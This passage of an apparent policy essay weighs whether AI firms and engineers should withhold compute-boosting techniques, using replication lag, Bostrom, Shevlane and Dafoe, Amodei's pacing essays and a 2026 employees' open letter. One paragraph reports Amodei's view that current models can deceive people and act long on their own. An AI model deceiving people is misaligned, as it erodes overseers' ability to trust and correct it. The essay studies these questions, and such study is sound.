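The most common objection to withholding is that rivals soon find the same thing. The table shows that the strength of this objection depends on L. If L is three months, withholding still has an effect, but a small one that takes constant secrecy to maintain. L has to be a year or more for withholding to cause a delay of several months.

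Bostrom's analysis mostly supports the premise that sharing speeds progress. He distinguishes a general rule in favour of openness from one developer's choice to be more open than is profitable. A general rule might slow progress, because firms that can't profit from their ideas have less reason to look for them. A single developer's openness leaves other firms' incentives largely unchanged, so it plausibly speeds progress, especially in process innovations, which include systems techniques. He also cites an economic model by Saint-Paul in which even a single philanthropic developer can slow growth by crowding out commercial research, so he regards the question as open.

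Bostrom expected opening existing research to have little immediate effect because so much was already public. Developers have published less since 2017. In the discovery model, a single open firm can halve the others' wait when most firms are silent. A firm's decision to publish or withhold therefore matters more now than when he wrote.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether publishing research gives more help to people who would cause harm or to people who would prevent it. The answer depends on whether the attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether a remedy exists and can spread. Publishing a software flaw often favours the defenders, because the maker can write a patch and send it to all users. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research, since many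 harmful uses of AI would exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, which are much harder to fix.

No patch can protect against a faster kernel, which makes computing cheaper for attackers and defenders alike. The most important question in the framework is therefore what attackers would get even if the technique were withheld, which depends on how long replication takes. Withholding a technique for three months gives defenders at most three months to prepare. The framework fits rival developers less well, because they are not attackers, and a careful rival with cheaper training might do more safety work. Applying it to a race between developers assumes that the race itself is harmful.

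### Whether late delays are worth more

Amodei argues in his September essay that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the time. The models of that period could not deceive people or act for long on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models do show these problems. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

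AI agents also help with safety research, so a month of delay now allows more safety work than it used to. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes one person who used to think that slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. But agents also speed up capabilities research. The case for late delays depends on each extra month helping safety work more than it would have earlier, and nobody has measured whether it does.

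Withholding can't provide the year or two that Amodei has in mind, since even a technique that doubles effective compute gains a firm only a few months. The firm also has to time the withholding well. A secret that lasts a year lets it misjudge when the danger will arrive by most of a year, but one that lasts three months is wasted if the firm withholds the technique too early. If rivals catch up quickly, the argument for late restraint therefore holds only if the firm knows roughly when the dangerous capability is due, or withholds continuously.

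### Spending a lead on safety

Bostrom's main worry about openness is that developers who share their source code and scientific insights stay close together in the race. In a close race, a firm that adopts a safety method that slows development or reduces performance may lose, so the winner is likely to be one that skipped it. Secrecy can widen the gap between developers and give the leader time to be careful.

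Suppose two firms are level, G is 12, and one firm finds a technique that doubles effective compute. By using it privately, the firm moves 3.3 months ahead. It then stops all progress for six weeks to work on safety, and is still nearly two months ahead. But if the rival gets the technique in month 3, the lead disappears and the firm that paused is six weeks behind. Keeping the technique secret for longer only delays this. To pause for six weeks without falling behind, the firm needs a steady supply of secret techniques, and according to the table above, each must stay secret for at least six months. If L is three months, the firm has only a three-week lead to use for a pause. The rival may also have its own secrets, which would reduce the lead.

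A firm can also keep its lead without giving up any of it for safety, though Anthropic's record suggests that at least one firm sometimes gives up some. Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but this is his own account. Outsiders who can't see the techniques can't tell how large the lead was or how much of it the firm gave up.

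Others see a developer with a large lead as the danger. Bostrom says one advantage of openness is that it may prevent a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, likewise says it is justified to fear a concentration of power over AI and its values. *Should AI Be Open*, an essay on the Future of Life Institute's website, argues that the case for openness depends on how fast AI improves. If AI improves slowly, many developers will have roughly equal systems and the main question is who controls them, which favours openness. If it jumps quickly from below human ability to far above it, a developer has to be prepared beforehand. Longer secrecy increases both the benefit and the danger, so this dispute matters little if L is three months and a great deal if it is two years.

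### Whether other firms follow

Unlike a secret, a norm depends for its effect on what other firms decide to do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his version of this the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

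In an older example, AI21 Labs trained a model like OpenAI's GPT-2 and followed OpenAI's release schedule, although it did not agree that the risks justified the wait. According to Shevlane, it did so out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the matter. If a norm of this kind led the last open developers to stop publishing, rivals would take longer to replicate techniques that a firm holds back, an effect no firm can achieve by keeping its own secrets.

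Restraint can also provoke the opposite reaction. EleutherAI, Meta and the developers of BLOOM released their models partly because they objected to how closed OpenAI and others had become. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a firm has to stay near the front to set an example, and so draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks the practices at Anthropic's "top" are still far from adequate. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead speeds up the field.

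A norm of restraint is hard to establish for systems techniques because outsiders usually can't see the restraint. They can tell that a company has not released a model, but not that its engineers decided against writing a kernel. Hiding a technique's existence is the surest way to protect it, but a firm that does this can't cite the technique as an example of restraint. It can announce a general policy, as Anthropic did in 2023, and hope that others believe it.

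### What restraint costs the firm, researchers and users

Anthropic's founding argument is that someone concerned about safety should work at the frontier. The company wrote in 2023 that many safety problems may appear only in very capable models, and that methods such as having models supervise each other work only on large ones. Too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

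A commenter on StanislavKrym's post puts this as a bet. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if a careful firm builds it quickly and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. A careful firm that stops alone gives up 20 percentage points. A firm that forgoes a single technique stays in the race, but if its chance of being first drops from 50 to 45 per cent, the overall chance of a good outcome falls from 70 to 69. The delay to rivals and to the firm itself would have to raise that chance by at least one point to make up for this. Every firm can consider itself the careful one, so the argument gives all of them a reason to continue.

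How much a firm loses by not building a technique depends on how soon a rival finds it and whether the rival publishes it. If a rival publishes within three months, the restrained firm can adopt the technique then and recover its position. When lags are this short, the firm loses little by holding back, but its restraint is also ineffective. If a rival finds the technique and keeps it secret for a year, the restrained firm stays behind for that year. Giving up techniques that double effective compute is especially risky, because they are worth about as much as the gap between leading American firms.

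The harm to outside researchers is easier to reduce. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in 1989 that secrecy in technology does more harm than good in the long term, and that open societies therefore tend to outperform secretive ones. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* gives his definition of openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". Voters and legislators may need to know how fast a developer's models are improving, but they hardly need to know how its kernels divide up a chip's registers. Bostrom recommends this kind of partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. Embedded evaluators could do the same for techniques that a firm doesn't want to publish. Meta complained that restricted access to models' weights kept researchers from studying language models, but a firm can provide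 that access while keeping its training software secret.

Secrecy limits what researchers can do with the computing power they have. A technique that halves the cost of running a model lets a university test twice as many safety methods on it, or a company serve more customers, for the same money. Bostrom judges that faster AI progress is probably good for society in the short and medium term, mainly because many industries would benefit economically. He leaves the long term, on which the argument for restraint depends, to a separate analysis. Whether cheaper computing helps safety more than capabilities depends on who uses it and on what limits their work. These losses last as long as the lag, so users and safety researchers lose little if L is three months.

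### If another engineer takes the job

An engineer who refuses to write a faster kernel may achieve nothing if the employer hires somebody else to write it. This is the rediscovery objection applied to one person. In both cases, the delay lasts from when the work would have been done until a substitute does it.

Suppose the engineer would have finished the kernel in three months, but the firm takes two months to find a replacement, who then needs four. The kernel arrives three months late. With a multiplier of 1.15, this delays the firm's capabilities by at most three weeks, and the delay stops growing once the kernel is in use. If a rival publishes an equivalent before then, the delay is shorter.

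Replacing an engineer rarely makes up for the whole loss, however, because experienced engineers are scarce and hiring one probably leaves another job in the industry undone. But the loss is small because the industry is large. Zeki's data covers 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. If they all contributed equally, and progress were proportional to their number, a year's work by one of them would advance the companies by 25 minutes. An engineer a hundred times as productive as the average would still advance them by less than two days. Many refusals matter even less now that agents can write attention kernels in a week.

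An engineer's stated reasons for refusing work may affect an employer more than the loss of the work does. Amodei's experience with job candidates suggests that companies notice when several people turn them down for the same reason. This effect doesn't depend on whether rivals take three months or two years to replicate a technique. An engineer who quietly declines a task doesn't send the employer this message. Engineers can also feel the conflict and stay in their jobs. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the employees' open letter of July 2026, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

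### Acting alone and acting together

The letter's signatories, 1,224 employees of frontier developers, argue that individual restraint isn't enough. They write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of pacing AI development, but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

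OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. A count on 28 July, when it had fewer signatures, found 546 from Anthropic (9.8 per cent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind division (1.9 per cent of the staff counted for Google). The signatories include several of the companies' chief scientists, which gives them more influence than their numbers alone would. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the signatories still understate the danger. He argues that if engineers disagreed as much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

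In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules, not "private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September, according to Axios, both companies were delaying some models and pausing some training, but neither was stopping development.

When one firm keeps its techniques secret, its rivals fall behind by a fixed amount, which is 12 weeks in the earlier example if L is a year. If all developers agreed not to build such techniques, nobody would find and use them a few months later, and the whole frontier would grow 22.5 per cent more slowly. It would be 2.7 months behind where it would otherwise have been after one year, and 5.4 months behind after two. The delay would keep growing for as long as the agreement held, so cheating, rather than the replication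 lag, would limit it.

Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, but Amodei recommends more than 60 for legislation that would bind every developer. The difference gives some idea of how much further a firm will go if others do the same. Some measures need no agreement because they benefit the firm that takes them. Mowshowitz thinks each developer invests less in alignment than its own interests justify, so a developer could gain overall by moving staff there.

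An agreement about systems techniques would be unusually hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and see whether a large training run is under way, but they can't detect a better kernel this way, so firms would have to open their code to evaluators. Antitrust law may also forbid competitors to agree on the pace of their work, which is one reason Amodei wants governments involved. Unless chip makers such as Nvidia also joined the agreement, they would keep supplying AI developers with many of the techniques the developers had promised not to build.
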